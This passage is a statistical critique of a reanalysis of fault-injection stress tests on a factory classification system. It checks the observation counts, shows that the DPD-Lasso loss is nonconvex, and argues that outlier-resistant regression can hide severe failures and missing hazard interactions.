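The two accounts are compatible if "complete failure" means that a task on a failed node returns nothing when reassignment is off. The difference matters to a factory because a system that loses one task in six needs a retry rule, while one that stops whenever a node fails has no working backup. The testers would need to report the share of tasks completed at each level, with and without reassignment, to distinguish the two.

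The accounts also label the noise levels in opposite ways. Zeng and colleagues list a low signal-to-noise ratio as level 0, which elsewhere in their design means no hazard. The reanalysis lists a high ratio as level 0, which makes more sense because a high ratio means less noise. An analyst who took Zeng and colleagues' table literally would reverse the sign of the noise effect.

### How many observations were there?

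The reanalysis uses 14,901 observations, about twice the 7,290 tasks in the original experiment, even though the team had removed some of the data. (One formula gives the number as 4,901, but the size of the training set, 10,430, is 70% of 14,901.)

The likely explanation is that each observation is one classifier's result on one task, and each task used three classifiers. Since 14,901 is 3 × 4,967, this would leave 4,967 tasks, which fits the original design. The 162 scenarios without network hazards contain 810 tasks, and the other 1,296 scenarios contain at least three clean tasks each, or 3,888. The total is at least 4,698 tasks, and somewhat more if some scenarios had only one task with hazards.

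If this reconstruction is right, at most 966 observations, or 6.5% of the data, involve a hazard. Of the 162 remaining combinations, 161 contain at least one hazard, and each of those affects at most two tasks, with three results per task. A model could therefore predict most of the observations well and still be badly wrong about the hazards.

### A regression that resists outliers

Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, so a few extreme results can have a large influence. The reanalysis team developed a method called DPD-Lasso to reduce that influence. It closely resembles a method that Kawashima and Fujisawa (2016), in *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence*, had already proposed. The procedure is roughly as follows:

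1. Fit a regression and calculate each observation's error, *r*.
2. Give each observation a weight proportional to exp(−α*r*²/2σ²), where σ is the typical size of an error and α controls how quickly the weights fall.
3. Fit the regression again using these weights, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients.
4. Repeat until the coefficients stop changing.

With α = 1, an observation has a weight of 1 if it matches its prediction exactly, 0.61 if it is one σ away, and 0.01 if it is three σ away. The penalty in step 3, called the *lasso*, shrinks all the coefficients and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero.

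In simulations with 1,000 observations and 50 predictors, the team corrupted up to 10% of the data with large shifts in both the predictors and the outcome. The ordinary lasso deteriorated sharply, while DPD-Lasso and an older robust method, SparseLTS, remained stable. DPD-Lasso had slightly lower errors than SparseLTS on corrupted data, but on clean data it was worse at identifying which predictors mattered.

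The team then used the factory data to predict F1 and computing time. It trained each method on a random 70% of the observations, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times. DPD-Lasso had lower prediction errors than the ordinary lasso and SparseLTS for both outcomes.

The advantage over the ordinary lasso is puzzling. The team measured prediction error as root-mean-square error, which least squares is designed to minimise. With 10,430 training observations and about 20 coefficients, chance errors in the coefficients should increase the prediction error by only about 0.1%. No other linear formula with the same predictors could do much better on average, and an ordinary lasso with a well-chosen penalty should come close to least squares. A clear gap suggests some other difference, such as too strong a penalty in the ordinary lasso or different treatment of outliers in the test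 data.

### Is the loss function convex?

The reanalysis team treats the function its method minimises as convex, or bowl-shaped. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill on a convex function can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest.

Two distant observations are enough to test the claim. Suppose the results are 0 and 10, and the model has a single coefficient, β, which predicts the same value for both. With σ and α fixed at 1 and no lasso penalty, the loss is

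−ln[exp(−β²/2) + exp(−(10 − β)²/2)].

The loss is almost exactly 0 at β = 0 and β = 10, but 11.8 at β = 5. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so this loss is not convex. It has two valleys, one at each observation, and the starting point determines which one the algorithm finds.

Lozano and Meinshausen (2013), in *Minimum Distance Estimation for Robust High-Dimensional Regression*, use essentially the same loss, call it "globally non-convex", and explain that no convex loss can ignore very large errors. Liu, Chi and Lange (2022), in *A Sharper Computational Tool for L2E Regression*, also describe a closely related loss as nonconvex. Kawashima and Fujisawa warn that the starting value is important. If a hazard in a fault-injection test leaves some runs intact and ruins others, the starting value could determine which group the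 method treats as normal.

The choice of σ also matters. The reanalysis team calculates it from all the errors without weights, so outliers inflate it. In the example with two observations, this gives σ² = 50. The loss then has a single minimum at β = 5, the ordinary average, and the method no longer resists outliers. Lozano and Meinshausen show that a very large scale turns their method back into the ordinary lasso.

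The effect is weaker when outliers are less common. If 10% of observations are outliers, all equally far from the rest, each keeps a weight of about 0.4% with α = 1, or 25% with α = 0.25, however far away they are. Kawashima and Fujisawa avoid much of this problem by using the weighted errors to estimate σ.

### When the outliers are the result

A method that discounts extreme results is useful if those results are mistakes, such as a computing time of several days recorded because of a logging error. In a stress test, however, extreme results may be what the tester is looking for. SAS, a maker of statistical software, advises users of its robust regression procedure to distinguish outliers from "important extreme cases", which can occur when experimenters set the factors to extreme values. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend designing tests to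 find rare, severe failures, because these don't show up in average success rates.

Suppose, for example, that a healthy classifier has an F1 score of 0.8 and a frozen one scores 0. If one of a printer's three classifiers freezes, the scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.53. A regression that gives the zero little weight will predict about 0.8, so the hazard will appear to do no harm.

Discounting can also remove an interaction. In the invented example, the additive prediction is exactly right for every scenario except AB and ABC. An outlier-resistant regression with no interaction terms (σ fixed at 5 points, α = 1, no lasso penalty) makes nearly the same predictions. It predicts about 73% accuracy for AB, where the actual accuracy is 50%, and gives AB less than one ten-thousandth of the weight of a perfectly fitted scenario. The tester therefore gets nearly the same wrong prediction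 from the full factorial design as from a one-at-a-time test.

*An examination of outliers and interaction in a nonreplicated two-way table* (1990) notes that outliers often look like interactions when there is only one result per scenario. Davies and Terbeck (1998) use this similarity in *Interactions and outliers in the two-way analysis of variance*. They prove that a regression based on absolute errors can identify certain patterns of interaction, even with one result per scenario.

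A tester can use outlier-resistant regression in the same way, as a search tool, by first investigating the scenarios with the lowest weights. If repeated runs confirm a low score, the tester should include it in the results at full weight. The tester should also include the interaction terms before discounting anything, so that the method compares each run with others in the same scenario. Even then, a hazard that ruins one run in ten will look harmless if the method discounts the ruined runs, so the tester should report the rate of severe failures as well as the regression results.

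### The missing interactions

The reanalysis has 20 predictors, built from the five remaining hazards, the five printers and the three classifiers for each printer. Giving each level its own 0/1 variable, except for one baseline level per factor, would take 9 predictors for the hazards, 4 for the printers and 10 for the classifiers, or 23 in total. The team must therefore have coded some factors more compactly, for example by entering each hazard as a single number. Including every interaction between two hazards would add 32 predictors to the full coding. The team mentions no interaction terms in its description of the predictors.

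The published results for the factory data include prediction errors but no coefficients for the hazards, so readers can't tell whether failed sensors do more damage than noise or whether each makes the other worse. Even if the coefficients were published, the lasso would have shrunk them, and a coefficient of zero would not prove that a hazard was harmless.

An analyst could probably detect a large interaction in the original data. To measure how noise changes the effect of losing 20% of the sensors, the analyst would compare four groups, each with 27 scenarios and up to 54 tasks under the intended conditions. If F1 varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.15, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.04, and the analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.11. This estimate is optimistic because the test reuses the 95 original samples. The analyst would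 need only the average score and the number of tasks for each of the 162 combinations.
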